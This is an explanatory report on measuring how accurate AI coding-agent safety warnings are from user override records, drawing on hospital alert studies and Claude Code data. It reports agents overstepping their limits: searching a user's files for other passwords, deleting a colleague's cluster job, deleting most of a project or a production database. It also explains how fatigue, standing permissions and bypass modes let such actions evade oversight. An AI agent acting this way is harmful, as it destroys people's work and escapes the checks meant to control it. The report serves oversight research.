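The recorded outcome may be wrong even if nobody changes their behaviour. In the earlier example, users overrode 780 of 1,000 warnings and 60 of those 780 actions did harm, so *h* was 7.7%. Now suppose people discover only half of the harm.

| | Harmful overrides | Harm rate among 780 overrides |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 60 | 7.7% |
| What the developer records | 30 | 3.8% |

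The measured harm rate is half the true rate, *h*, and would still be half with a million overrides. In general, the measured rate is *h* times the share of harmful outcomes that someone detects, provided nobody records harm that didn't happen.

Missing some of the harmful outcomes also shifts the limits on *p*. With all 60 recorded, *p* had to be between 6% and 28%, whatever the heeded actions would have done. A developer who knows of only 30 would calculate 3% to 25%. That range still includes the example's true value of 20%, but if all the heeded actions would have done harm, the true value would be 28% and the range would exclude it. The limits are therefore reliable only if the outcomes of the overridden actions are recorded correctly.

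Some kinds of harm are also noticed more often than others. Suppose 390 of the 780 overrides are file deletions and 390 are uploads of confidential data, and 30 actions in each group are harmful. People notice 90% of the harmful deletions, because somebody goes looking for the file, but only 10% of the harmful uploads. The developer records 27 harmful deletions and three harmful uploads, so warnings about deletions seem nine times as precise as warnings about uploads, even though they are equally precise.

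Delay in discovering harm causes a similar error, but one that shrinks with time. If 20 of the 60 harmful outcomes come to light within a day and another 20 within a month, the measured rate is 2.6% after a day and 5.1% after a month. Newer overrides therefore tend to look safer than older ones. A developer who changes the safeguard and compares the latest week with the previous quarter could see a fall in measured harm only because the latest week's harm has had less time to come to light.

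Hospitals have trouble detecting harm even when a cheap test exists. Van der Sijs and colleagues found clinically relevant QT prolongation in one-third of patients who had an ECG both before and after an overridden alert. This is only a sign of risk, but nobody would have known about it without an ECG. Counting every untested patient as unharmed would make the alerts look far less useful than they were. Applying the one-third rate to every patient could overstate their usefulness, because doctors may have tested the patients they were most worried about.

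Users have less reason to look for damage after overriding an agent's warning, because they have just decided that the action was safe. Careful teams may therefore appear to have worse records. A team that inspects its repositories after every approved deletion will find more lost work than one that waits for complaints, even if the first team loses less.

People can also blame an override for harm it didn't cause. If a database fails an hour after a user approves a change to it, people may blame the change when the disk was about to fail anyway. In the Boston intensive care study, reviewers were sure that the drug was responsible in only four of 56 events. These errors raise *h* and could partly cancel the effect of undetected harm, but there is no reason to expect the two to balance.

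### Was it authorised, or did it do damage?

Two evaluators can agree on what happened and still label the outcome differently. In another example from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Suppose the safeguard stops the deletion, the user glances at the name and approves, and the job turns out to belong to a colleague, who loses two days of work. An evaluator who asks whether the user authorised the action will label it acceptable, while one who asks whether it caused damage will label it harmful.

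A warning can also be right when no harm follows the override. For example, an agent that hits a login error and searches the user's files for other passwords has gone beyond its instructions, even if it finds nothing and does no damage.

Published evaluations differ on whether a user's consent changes how an action is counted. Yan decided in advance which actions were overreach and counted them as overreach even if a participant approved them. Among participants with standing rules, 148 such actions ran, 133 of them after the participant approved them. *MasDrift* (2026), which tests whether teams of agents respect the limits on their authority, does not count an action as an autonomous violation if it runs only after the user confirms it. Under that rule, the 133 approved actions would not count as autonomous violations.

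Both rules suit their purposes, since Yan wanted to know whether people stop an agent that goes too far and *MasDrift* concerns what agents do without permission. But *MasDrift*'s rule can't be used to score overridden warnings. Every override is a confirmation, so *h* would be zero by definition, and a warning could never be shown to have been right, however much damage followed. *MasDrift* also assumes by default that the user consents to everything, so a safeguard that asked about every restricted action would score perfectly on unauthorised actions without preventing any of the restricted ones.

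Authorisation has the advantage that people can usually agree on it. For *Same Operation, Different Permission*, three annotators independently labelled 200 cases as lawful or forbidden and were unanimous on 186. They could see the policy, the request and the evidence, and didn't have to predict whether anyone would miss a file. But two cases that the experts considered lawful could not be settled under a stricter reading of who had issued the approval. The cancelled job raises the same difficulty, since a user can consent to losing their own work but perhaps not a colleague's.

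### An attempt to grade both

In Anthropic's comparison of real sessions from May and June 2026, a model scored how severe the harm was and how explicit the user's request was separately, each from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file, which is reversible and affects only the user's own workspace, scored 0 for severity. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code, scored 10.

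The figures given earlier, 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode, are the shares of sessions with an action that scored 7 or more for severity and that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Clicking "approve" evidently didn't count as explicitly asking, or the manual sessions would have had very little unrequested harm. This avoids the circular reasoning of treating every approved action as acceptable.

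The severity scale also partly accounts for precautions, because an action that can be undone scores lower. But a model grading a session can only consider what the session contains. If the user had copied the database the night before and the session didn't show it, the deletion might score 7 although nobody lost anything. The grades don't depend on someone reporting the damage, so delay matters less, but they are partly forecasts.

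The more serious limitation is that Anthropic graded only sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Both figures therefore exclude any harm the pipeline missed. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode, which Anthropic did not report. The next table shows how the same amount of serious harm could produce both percentages.

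| Hypothetical sessions | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged for review | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Flagged, with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.063% |

Extra harmless sessions would lower the auto mode figure at every severity level, so they could explain why Anthropic found a gap at every level it tested. The gap could equally reflect real protection. If the pipeline flags sessions in which the agent attempts something dangerous, auto mode would have a lower rate because its classifier stopped more of the attempts. Anthropic's other tests also favoured auto mode, so some real protection is likely, but the flagged sessions alone aren't enough to measure it.

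Neither percentage is an estimate of *h*. Approving a routine prompt in manual mode is not an override. In auto mode, the 2.4% combines serious harm from actions the classifier missed with serious harm from actions it blocked and the user then allowed. Only the second kind is evidence about whether the classifier's warnings were right.

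## How do fatigue and standing permissions change which warnings are overridden?

The earlier examples gave users fixed override rates, such as 30% for harmful actions (*r*₁) and 90% for harmless ones (*r*₀). Real users approve more when they are tired, rushed or used to the prompts, and many eventually arrange not to be asked. The harm rate among overrides, *h*, can therefore change from month to month, or differ between teams, even if the safeguard and the agent stay the same.

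### What 1,053 testers approved

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Once per session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

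Testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length. Anthropic also reports how many commands only the tester blocked and how many only auto mode blocked. The other two figures in this table are calculated from the totals.

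| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

If auto mode had stopped its 937 commands and asked the testers about each one, and they had answered as they did in the study, they would have overridden 85% of the warnings. A developer who counted every override as a false alarm would estimate block precision, *p*, at 15%, although every command was dangerous. The same method would make the warnings look about three times as precise early in a session as late in the session.

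Real users might reject more dangerous commands than the testers did, because the testers had no code of their own at risk. The testers also saw ordinary permission prompts, without being told that a reviewer had judged the command dangerous. An explicit warning might have made more of them stop, though hospital prescribers routinely override explicit warnings. Anthropic was also testing its own product, in support of a decision to make auto mode the default.

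The fall from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group or whether the vendor randomised when the command appeared.

### Which requests people scrutinise

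Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in production, according to the same article. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 93%. If both figures cover similar users, the share of prompts they reject has more than halved.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, because most prompts concern routine commands. If one prompt in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.5% of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they evidently don't approve everything.

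One reason may be that a plan gives users more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes plans and previews of file changes as the most informative approval requests. The most common request in production, a raw one-line command, is among the least informative. Rejecting a plan can also be milder than refusing a command. Claude Code's option for rejecting a plan is "No, keep planning", which lets the user ask for changes, so many of the 39% may be revisions to plans that weren't dangerous.

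Software practitioners report similar differences in their own behaviour. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 people about permission requests. Of these, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than others, and 30.8% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. A third said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approve requests by default. One interviewee described giving up on reading anything when a delivery was due in three hours.

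These answers are self-reports, but they suggest that *r*₁ is lower for a deletion at work on a quiet day than for an obscure script just before a deadline. An estimate from one setting may not hold in the other.

### What fatigue does to the estimate

The next table uses the earlier example of 1,000 warnings, 200 of them about harmful actions. Only the users' attention changes from row to row. The safeguard and the flagged actions stay the same, so *p* is always 20%. The last column gives the range of values for *p* that are consistent with the log if we assume nothing about the heeded warnings.

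| Users' state | *r*₁ | *r*₀ | Overrides | Harmful overrides | *h* | Possible *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 30% | 90% | 780 | 60 | 7.7% | 6% to 28% |
| Tiring | 60% | 95% | 880 | 120 | 13.6% | 12% to 24% |
| Tired | 90% | 99% | 972 | 180 | 18.5% | 18% to 21% |
| Approving everything | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 200 | 20.0% | 20% |

As *r*₁ and *r*₀ both approach 100%, users behave more like the indiscriminate ones described earlier. The harm rate *h* approaches *p* and the range narrows to a point, while the number of harmful actions that run rises from 60 to 200. A developer who saw only *h* might think the warnings had become more than twice as accurate.

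Anthropic's testers would be near the bottom of this table. They approved about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session and 95% late in it. The experiment has no approval rate for harmless commands, but the production figure of 97% is a rough substitute. With those rates and a true *p* of 20%, *h* would be 17.6% early and 19.7% late. Both are close to 20% because the testers rejected so few commands.

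Fatigue makes people more likely to approve an action only when approving is the easier option. In auto mode, overriding a block takes more effort than leaving it in place, so fatigue would probably lower the override rates for both harmful and harmless actions. If users overrode 3% of the warnings about harmful actions and 9% of the others, there would be 78 overrides, six of them for harmful actions. The harm rate would be 7.7%, the same as for fresh users, but *p* could now be anywhere from 0.6% to 93%.

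Auto mode's warnings are also rarer than manual prompts. At Gusto, which Anthropic describes as using auto mode in production, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a denial. Few users there would face 50 warnings in a session, so the drop to 5% may not apply to them.

The safeguard's settings could affect how tired users get. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a fixed number of reviews, then becomes less reliable with each further one. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the safeguard referred every action to the reviewer, but only 42% did when it referred 64% of them. Turan assumed the rate at which the reviewer tires rather than measuring it in people. Assuming that a fresh reviewer catches everything is also generous, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands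 even early on. But if people do tire in roughly this way, a developer who halves the number of warnings also changes *r*₁, so the old *h* no longer predicts the new one.

### Fatigue or justified trust?

Approval can also rise over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had proposed to open-source projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the proposals in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while leaving 22% fewer comments on the code. Approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything.

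Approval may have risen because the agents' code improved. All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the code got better. They favour habituation as the explanation because the reviewers whose approval rose most also tended to cut their comments most, but better code would need fewer comments too. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a later study of habituation in code review, found a change in behaviour but no matching decline in the language of the reviews. Both studies concern finished code, and reviewers may treat a warning about a single command differently.

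*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests monitoring human oversight by tracking how acceptance rates shift with fatigue. The override rate alone would not show whether users are tiring or fewer of the flagged actions are harmful. Suppose it rises from 78% to 88% in the 1,000-warning example. If users are tiring, as in the table's second row, 120 of the 880 overrides do harm and *h* rises from 7.7% to 13.6%. If users are as careful as before but only 33 of the flagged actions are now harmful, about 10 of the 880 overrides do harm and *h* falls to 1.1%.

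The outcomes can therefore help distinguish the two explanations. But fatigue and safer actions could also occur together, in which case *h* might barely change and a developer could wrongly conclude that nothing had happened.

### One approval can cover many actions

A standing permission is a rule that lets a whole class of actions run without a prompt. Claude Code offers to create one when it asks about a command in manual mode. The user can answer "Yes", or "Yes, and don't ask again" for a class of commands, such as all those that begin with `npm test`, which runs a project's tests. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code saves the rule for a shell command permanently, and the rule normally applies to all later sessions in the same repository. If the approved command chains several commands together, one answer can create up to five rules.

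*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of 11 coding agents, found that choosing "always allow" for one `git commit` command in OpenCode permits all later `git commit` commands.

How much a rule covers depends on its wording. Suppose a user allows every command that begins with `git push` because the agent keeps asking to upload finished work. The same command with an extra option deletes branches from a server, so the rule would also allow the deletion in the branch example. The user would have approved that deletion weeks earlier, while thinking about uploads.

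As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had manually created a rule allowing some shell commands, and Anthropic says that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% had allowed any shell command. Another 43% had allowed a programming-language interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because the agent can write a Python program to do almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had also allowed every command that begins with "python". One configuration file gave permanent approval to a command that starts Codex with its usual checks turned off.

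Standing permissions make it unclear what counts as an override. Suppose users approve 100 flagged actions, of which five do harm. Ten of the approvals also create rules that let another 490 actions run, and ten of those do harm. The harm rate is 5% among the actions users considered, but 2.5% among all 590. Only the 5% describes overrides, because nobody judged the other 490 actions individually and the safeguard might not have flagged them.

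Auto mode limits the problem by setting aside rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, because the commands that could do the most damage would otherwise bypass the classifier. Narrower rules still apply before the classifier does, so a user with many of them will get fewer warnings, mostly about actions they haven't already decided to trust. Two teams with the same agent and classifier could therefore have different values of *p* because their rules differ.

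### Users who are no longer asked

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, which skips nearly all permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. Actions in bypass mode can still do harm, but none of that harm counts towards *h* because there are no warnings to override.

The users who leave may differ from those who stay. Suppose half of the 1,000 warnings go to careful users and half go to users who approve everything. The careful users override 30% of the warnings about harmful actions and 90% of the rest. Each group gets 100 warnings about harmful actions.

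| Who still receives warnings | Overrides | Harmful overrides | *h* | True *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 890 | 130 | 14.6% | 20% |
| Careful users only | 390 | 30 | 7.7% | 20% |

If the users who approve everything switch to bypass mode, *h* falls by almost half. The warnings would seem less accurate, and recorded harm would drop from 130 cases to 30, even though the users who switched are no safer than before. But some of the users who switch are careful. Anthropic advises using bypass mode only in isolated environments, where Claude Code can't cause damage. If people followed that advice, the remaining warnings would come from riskier settings, and *p* would rise.

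Experience also affects which users are asked for approval. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code use, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. If both groups ran the same number of sessions, new users would account for more than half of the sessions with any manual decisions.

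Experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of work steps, compared with 5% for new users. These interruptions are neither overrides nor heeded warnings, so override data would miss much of the judgement that experienced users exercise.

Public reports of damage give some idea of what the missing cases look like. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents misusing file access, of which 158 described confirmed harm and the rest demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31, the prompts gave users too little information to make a sound decision (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

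In one report, a user of Cursor, another coding tool, turned off its deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user had decided only about the duplicates, so no override record would contain a separate decision about the lost files.

These counts can't be turned into rates, because people publish the failures they notice and nobody knows how many similar sessions went well. But far more of the reports involve automatic approval than uninformative prompts. Even a complete record of overrides would leave out many cases where user review failed.

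Product changes can also alter who is in the sample. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, users had to choose it, and the company aimed it at people who would otherwise have skipped permission checks. Anthropic's documentation now lists it as the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Override records from the spring therefore come from volunteers, while those from the autumn also include people who never changed a setting. A difference in *h* between the two periods could come from this change in users as well as from any change in the classifier.

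## What happens when safeguards are tuned on override records?

Developers may use override records to decide what to change in a product, and those changes can then alter the records. If users override nearly every warning of some type, developers may remove the warning or retrain the classifier to stop flagging those actions. That may be the right decision, but once the warning is gone, users can no longer override it, so developers can't use the records to detect a mistake.

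### How a useful warning gets removed

Suppose a safeguard warns users 1,000 times about deleting branches from a shared server. Users override 950 of the warnings, and five of those deletions destroy work that a colleague needed. The developer sees a 95% override rate and a harm rate among overrides, *h*, of about 0.5%. Two different situations could produce that record.

| Which deletions users declined | Harmful among 950 overridden | Harmful among 50 heeded | Losses with the warning | Losses without it |
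|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the dangerous ones | 5 | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Only harmless ones | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

If users declined mostly the dangerous deletions, the warning prevents 40 of 45 losses, or 89%, even though users override it 95% of the time. Removing it would make losses nine times as common. The warning interrupts users 25 times for each loss it prevents, which takes about four minutes if each interruption lasts ten seconds. If users declined only harmless deletions, the warning prevents nothing and the developer should remove it.

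Suppose the developer removes the warning in the first situation. The agent now deletes branches without stopping, and the override log no longer records these deletions. Colleagues who lose work may complain, but nothing connects their complaints to the removed warning. If the safeguard also issued 1,000 other warnings, of which users overrode 60%, the overall override rate falls from 77.5% to 60%. The developer may take this as a success and remove the next most overridden warning.

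Retraining can have the same effect. If the developer labels overridden actions safe and heeded actions unsafe, the five harmful deletions become examples of safe behaviour. The 40 harmful deletions that users declined are labelled correctly, but this may not help if users declined them for reasons missing from the classifier's input, such as a colleague still using the branch. If the classifier can't distinguish between the 1,000 deletions and 95% are labelled safe, it will learn to let them all through. The next round of training data will then contain no user decisions about branch deletions that could correct the error.

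Tests on synthetic dangerous actions, such as the ones OpenAI runs, could show that a change to a safeguard had removed some protection, but only for the kinds of action the tests include.

### The case for suppressing overridden alerts

Keeping every warning has a drawback too, because needless warnings make people less attentive. When the Boston hospital that Wong and colleagues studied moved to commercial software in 2015, the number of alerts rose about fivefold.

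A reviewer could identify faults in many of the new alerts. For example, when a doctor replaced one blood thinner with another, the software could warn against combining them because it still treated the old prescription as active. Wong and colleagues recommend suppressing alerts that clinicians appropriately override, so that clinicians can focus on the important ones.

Under this recommendation, an alert can be removed only if doctors often override it and reviewers have judged those overrides appropriate. The review prevents some mistakes, but the reviewers in Boston examined only overridden alerts, so they couldn't tell what would happen to patients whose doctors had been heeding an alert if it were removed. Some patients also came to harm after overrides that the reviewers had judged appropriate.

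### Which alerts would clinicians turn off?

Doctors at Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam complained that the prescribing software produced too many useless alerts. *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Van der Sijs, 2009) describes an attempt to find some that the hospital could safely turn off. The researchers took the 24 drug interaction alerts that doctors overrode most often, after excluding a few types, such as those about the timing of doses. These 24 accounted for 72% of all overridden interaction alerts in October 2005. The researchers asked 18 physicians and six hospital pharmacists whether the hospital could turn each one off everywhere without endangering patients.

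The respondents answered yes in 145 of 576 assessments (25%). No alert had unanimous support for being turned off, and only three had support from at least half of the respondents. Six of the physicians would not have turned off any alerts.

| Drug combination | Overrides in one month | Respondents who would turn the alert off |
|---|---|---|
| ACE inhibitor (for blood pressure) and diuretic | 312 | 7 of 24 |
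| Selective beta-blocker and insulin | 160 | 13 of 24 |
| Two drugs that lengthen the QT interval | 154 | 0 of 24 |
| Blood thinner and amiodarone or propafenone (for heart rhythm) | 47 | 12 of 24 |
| Beta-blocker and anti-inflammatory painkiller | 37 | 12 of 24 |
| Tacrolimus (for transplant patients) and drugs that slow its breakdown | 27 | 0 of 24 |

Doctors overrode the insulin and QT alerts almost the same number of times, but 13 respondents would have turned off the insulin alert and none would have turned off the QT alert. Across all 24 alerts, respondents were somewhat more willing to turn off those with more overrides (a correlation of 0.44). The override figures are counts rather than rates because the software didn't log the alerts that doctors heeded.

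Respondents who wanted to turn an alert off most often said that doctors already knew about the interaction (57 times) or that the hospital already monitored its effects (47 times). They also said the interaction wasn't serious, doctors combined the drugs on purpose, or they never did anything in response. Those who wanted to keep an alert mostly said the interaction was serious or doctors might not know about it.

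Some of the reasons for removal applied to only part of the hospital. Internists and cardiologists often wanted to turn off alerts about potassium because they measured it routinely in their patients. Surgeons admitted that they didn't, and wanted to keep the alerts. If the hospital had counted overrides from all departments together, it could have turned off the alert for the surgeons' patients too, because the internists had good reason to ignore it. Similarly, two software teams may use the same agent when one backs up its database every hour and the other has no backup.

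Already knowing about a drug interaction is a weaker reason to dismiss a warning than it seems, because the warning can still catch an expert's slip. Van der Sijs cites a British study in which 57% of prescribing errors occurred when someone had the right plan but carried it out wrongly, for instance because they were busy or had been interrupted.

The same drug combination can also look safe in one hospital and not in another. In the Boston intensive care units, reviewers judged every override of the alert for amiodarone with digoxin, another heart drug, appropriate. In Rotterdam, 22 of the 24 respondents wanted to keep that alert. Both groups could be right, because intensive care staff watch their patients closely and the Rotterdam software covered ordinary wards, not intensive care.

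The most overridden alert in Rotterdam gave the same warning for a common, usually harmless case and a rarer, dangerous one. Starting an ACE inhibitor in a patient who already takes a diuretic can cause a severe drop in blood pressure, but adding a diuretic for a patient who already takes an ACE inhibitor is usually fine. In a simulation of the dangerous case, most of the doctors handled it incorrectly, probably because they were used to dismissing the alert. Turning the alert off would have removed the warning from the dangerous case too. Software at several other Dutch hospitals could use the order of the prescriptions to avoid the needless alerts, which van der Sijs considered a better solution.

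### What happened after hospitals removed alerts

Few studies have measured how alerts affect patients, let alone what happens after a hospital removes them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found only 11 studies of alerts that reported patient outcomes, and most of those studies found a benefit.

In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore turned off all drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. According to *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019), the share of drug orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Clinicians cancelled 7.4% of the orders that triggered alerts, up from 5.3%. They may have been paying more attention, or the hospital may just have removed the alerts they heeded least. Among other kinds of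 alert, they heeded duplicate-drug alerts as often as before and allergy alerts slightly less often.

Among orders that triggered a single alert, clinicians cancelled 398 because of an interaction alert in the five months before the change and 175 in the five months after it, even though the acceptance rate rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. Some of the 223 cancellations that no longer happened might have prevented dangerous combinations, and others might have stopped prescriptions that patients needed. The researchers didn't measure harm to patients, and they couldn't tell whether clinicians had later re-entered the orders they cancelled.

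A children's hospital had more encouraging results. In *Optimization of drug–drug interaction alert rules*, Simpao, Ahumada and Desai (2015) describe three rounds in which a committee deactivated interaction alerts it considered clinically irrelevant. The number of alerts pharmacists saw per 100 orders fell from about 59 to 25. The share of alerts they overrode also fell, from 93% to 86%, among the interaction alerts the committee had left unchanged. This is better evidence of improved attention than the Baltimore figures, because it compares responses to the same alerts. Simpao and colleagues found no reports of serious safety events linked to the deactivated alerts, though staff may not have recognised or reported every event.

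A national change to QT alerts in the Netherlands shows how removing alerts can go wrong. In May 2007, after complaints about too many alerts, experts cut the list of drugs that could trigger a QT alert in the Dutch drug database from 30 to 20. They relied on published research and did not measure outcomes. Van der Sijs applied the new rules to 49 earlier patients whose doctors had overridden a QT alert and who had ECGs from before and after the override.

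| Alerts under the old rules | Number | Patients at risk of a dangerous heart rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| Kept under the new rules | 23 | 7 (30%) |
| Dropped under the new rules | 26 | 8 (31%) |
| All | 49 | 15 (31%) |

The new rules would have cut the number of alerts by about half but missed more than half of the patients at risk. The remaining alerts would have been no more precise than the old ones. The rules considered only which drugs a patient was taking, although age, kidney function and heart disease also affect the risk. Doctors had overridden all 49 alerts, so their decisions also couldn't have shown which alerts to keep. The sample was small and limited to patients with suitable heart tracings, and nobody checked whether the patients at risk developed the dangerous rhythm. *Risk assessment tools for QT prolonging pharmacotherapy in older adults*, a later review, makes similar criticisms.

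Removing alerts worked better in a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, where researchers limited the alerts to drug combinations that are high-risk in intensive care. Patients received 12% fewer of those combinations. Four of the units had no interaction alerts before the trial, so part of the improvement may have come from adding useful alerts. The researchers have since published lists of the combinations that do and don't need an alert in intensive care, according to Medical Xpress (2024). They chose the trial's alerts by clinical risk, so the trial doesn't show that override rates would have led to the same choices.

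Measured outcomes can be misleading too. *Towards The Automated, Empirical Filtering of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* examined drugs that reportedly interact with a group of blood thinners that includes warfarin, and found that none significantly increased the risk of bleeding or clots. Physicians in all the hospitals involved had earlier asked for every alert to be turned off. If doctors were adjusting doses because they knew about the interactions, this result doesn't show that the combinations are safe without that care, or that the physicians were right about the alerts.

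### When software learns what users approve

A developer of AI agents could go further and train a model to make the user's decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an AI assistant should share in various situations. They then built a model that predicts a person's choices from their earlier decisions and those of similar people. Its predictions were right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time among those with the highest confidence.

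The correct answer in this study is whatever the participant chose. That makes sense for many decisions about personal data, since people differ in what they are willing to share. But Wu and colleagues found that participants often allowed too much or too little sharing, so a model that predicts their choices accurately will repeat their mistakes.

In Anthropic's experiment, 910 of 1,053 testers approved a dangerous command, so predicting whether users will approve a command can be very different from predicting whether it will cause harm. The next table compares auto mode with two hypothetical safeguards on the same commands.

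| Safeguard | Agreed with the tester | Dangerous commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 86% | 0% |
| Predicts every tester perfectly | 100% | 14% |
| Auto mode | 23% | 89% |

Auto mode would be by far the worst of the three safeguards at predicting the testers' decisions, but it blocked more dangerous commands than either of the others. The contrast is this large because every command in the test was dangerous. In ordinary use, most commands are harmless and users approve nearly all of them, so all three safeguards would agree with users most of the time. A safeguard could therefore predict users' decisions with high overall accuracy and still fail to block any of the few dangerous commands.

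Standing permissions let users tune a safeguard in a similar way without training. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 16 let users limit what the agent can access. Each "always allow" or session-wide approval widens those limits, and the survey found no product with a principled way to both widen and narrow them.

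The survey links overly broad access to a July 2025 incident in which Replit's programming agent deleted a production database. The agent was doing development work, but its settings also let it change production systems. The survey doesn't say that repeated approvals had created those settings, so the incident illustrates the danger of broad permissions but doesn't show how permissions become broad.

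### Using overrides to choose what to review

Override records are still useful for deciding which warnings to examine first. In Seoul, Park and colleagues picked 20 kinds of alert that doctors often overrode, then reviewed a random sample of both overridden and heeded cases. Removing all 20 kinds based on override rates alone would also have removed the minority of alerts that they found relevant.

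Reviewers often find that a warning needs repair. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* recommended 14 refinements but advised turning off only four alerts, and estimated that the changes would eliminate 32% of irrelevant alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert about suicidal patients that relied on old diagnoses in the patient's record, such as depression, instead of the reason for the current admission. Turning the alert off would have ended the false alarms, but correcting the trigger could end them and still protect patients at risk.

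St. Jude, a children's hospital in Tennessee, fixed an alert of this kind. About a fifth of the hospital's alerts over three years warned that a drug might raise a patient's potassium, which staff were already monitoring. St. Jude replaced the alert with one that appears only if the patient's earlier potassium levels were high. *Optimizing Hospital Electronic Prescribing Systems* reports that this and other changes reduced interruptions from interaction alerts by 40%.

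The developer in the branch example could similarly check whether a branch contains unmerged work and warn the user only if it does. Before removing the warning altogether, the developer should find out what was in the 50 branches that users declined to delete, which are still on the server unless someone has since deleted them.

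## How can override records be made to give a usable estimate?

Suppose a developer has records of 2,000 warnings. Users overrode 1,600 of them, and 40 of the resulting actions did harm, so the harm rate among overrides, *h*, is 2.5%. The other 400 actions were not taken, so they have no outcome. Block precision, *p*, is therefore between 2%, if none of those 400 actions would have done harm, and 22%, if all of them would have.

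To narrow that range, the developer can ask experts to review some of the heeded warnings, test how often users approve dangerous actions, or give some overrides extra weight so that they stand in for the missing cases. All three methods can put *p* at 5% in this example, but each relies on an assumption that may be wrong.

### What to log

All of these methods need more information than a count of approvals.

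| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Every flagged action, including those the agent replaced with another action, and the replacement | The override rate looks too high, and harm from the replacement goes unnoticed |
| The exact warning the user saw | A change in wording can look like a change in the safeguard |
| The decision and how long it took | Ignored warnings look like considered refusals |
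| Any edit to the action before it ran | The outcome belongs to a different action from the one flagged |
| Any standing rule that applied | Actions that nobody judged individually count as overrides |
| A date for checking the outcome, equally long after each warning | Recent overrides look safer than old ones |

Claude Code can export some of this. According to Anthropic's monitoring documentation, it records the time of each permission decision, whether the answer was yes or no, and where it came from. It distinguishes users who chose "No" from those who dismissed the prompt. An identifier links each decision to the result if the action ran, and an optional trace measures how long the action waited for a decision.

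By default, the export leaves out the commands, so a reviewer can't tell which branches an agent tried to delete. In interactive terminal sessions, decisions made without a prompt have the source "config" unless a hook made them, so the record doesn't show whether they came from a standing rule, the permission mode or company policy. A program that approves a command can also rewrite it, so the command in the decision record may differ from the one that ran.

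The definitions used in the records can change too. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code recorded some failed permission requests as refusals by the user. Anyone who combines older and newer records could therefore count technical faults as heeded warnings.

Claude Code also records whether an action succeeded, but this only means that it completed without an error, so deleting a branch that a colleague needs counts as a success. A reviewer has to check for harm later. For a deletion, this requires a record of what each branch contained when the safeguard stopped the command, because the branches may change or disappear before the review.

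### Reviewing the warnings that users heeded

The most direct correction is to find out what the heeded actions would have done. Suppose the developer picks 100 of the 400 at random and experts conclude that 15 would have done harm. Then about 60 of all 400 would probably have done harm. Adding the 40 harmful overrides gives 100 harmful actions out of 2,000, so the estimate of *p* is 5%.

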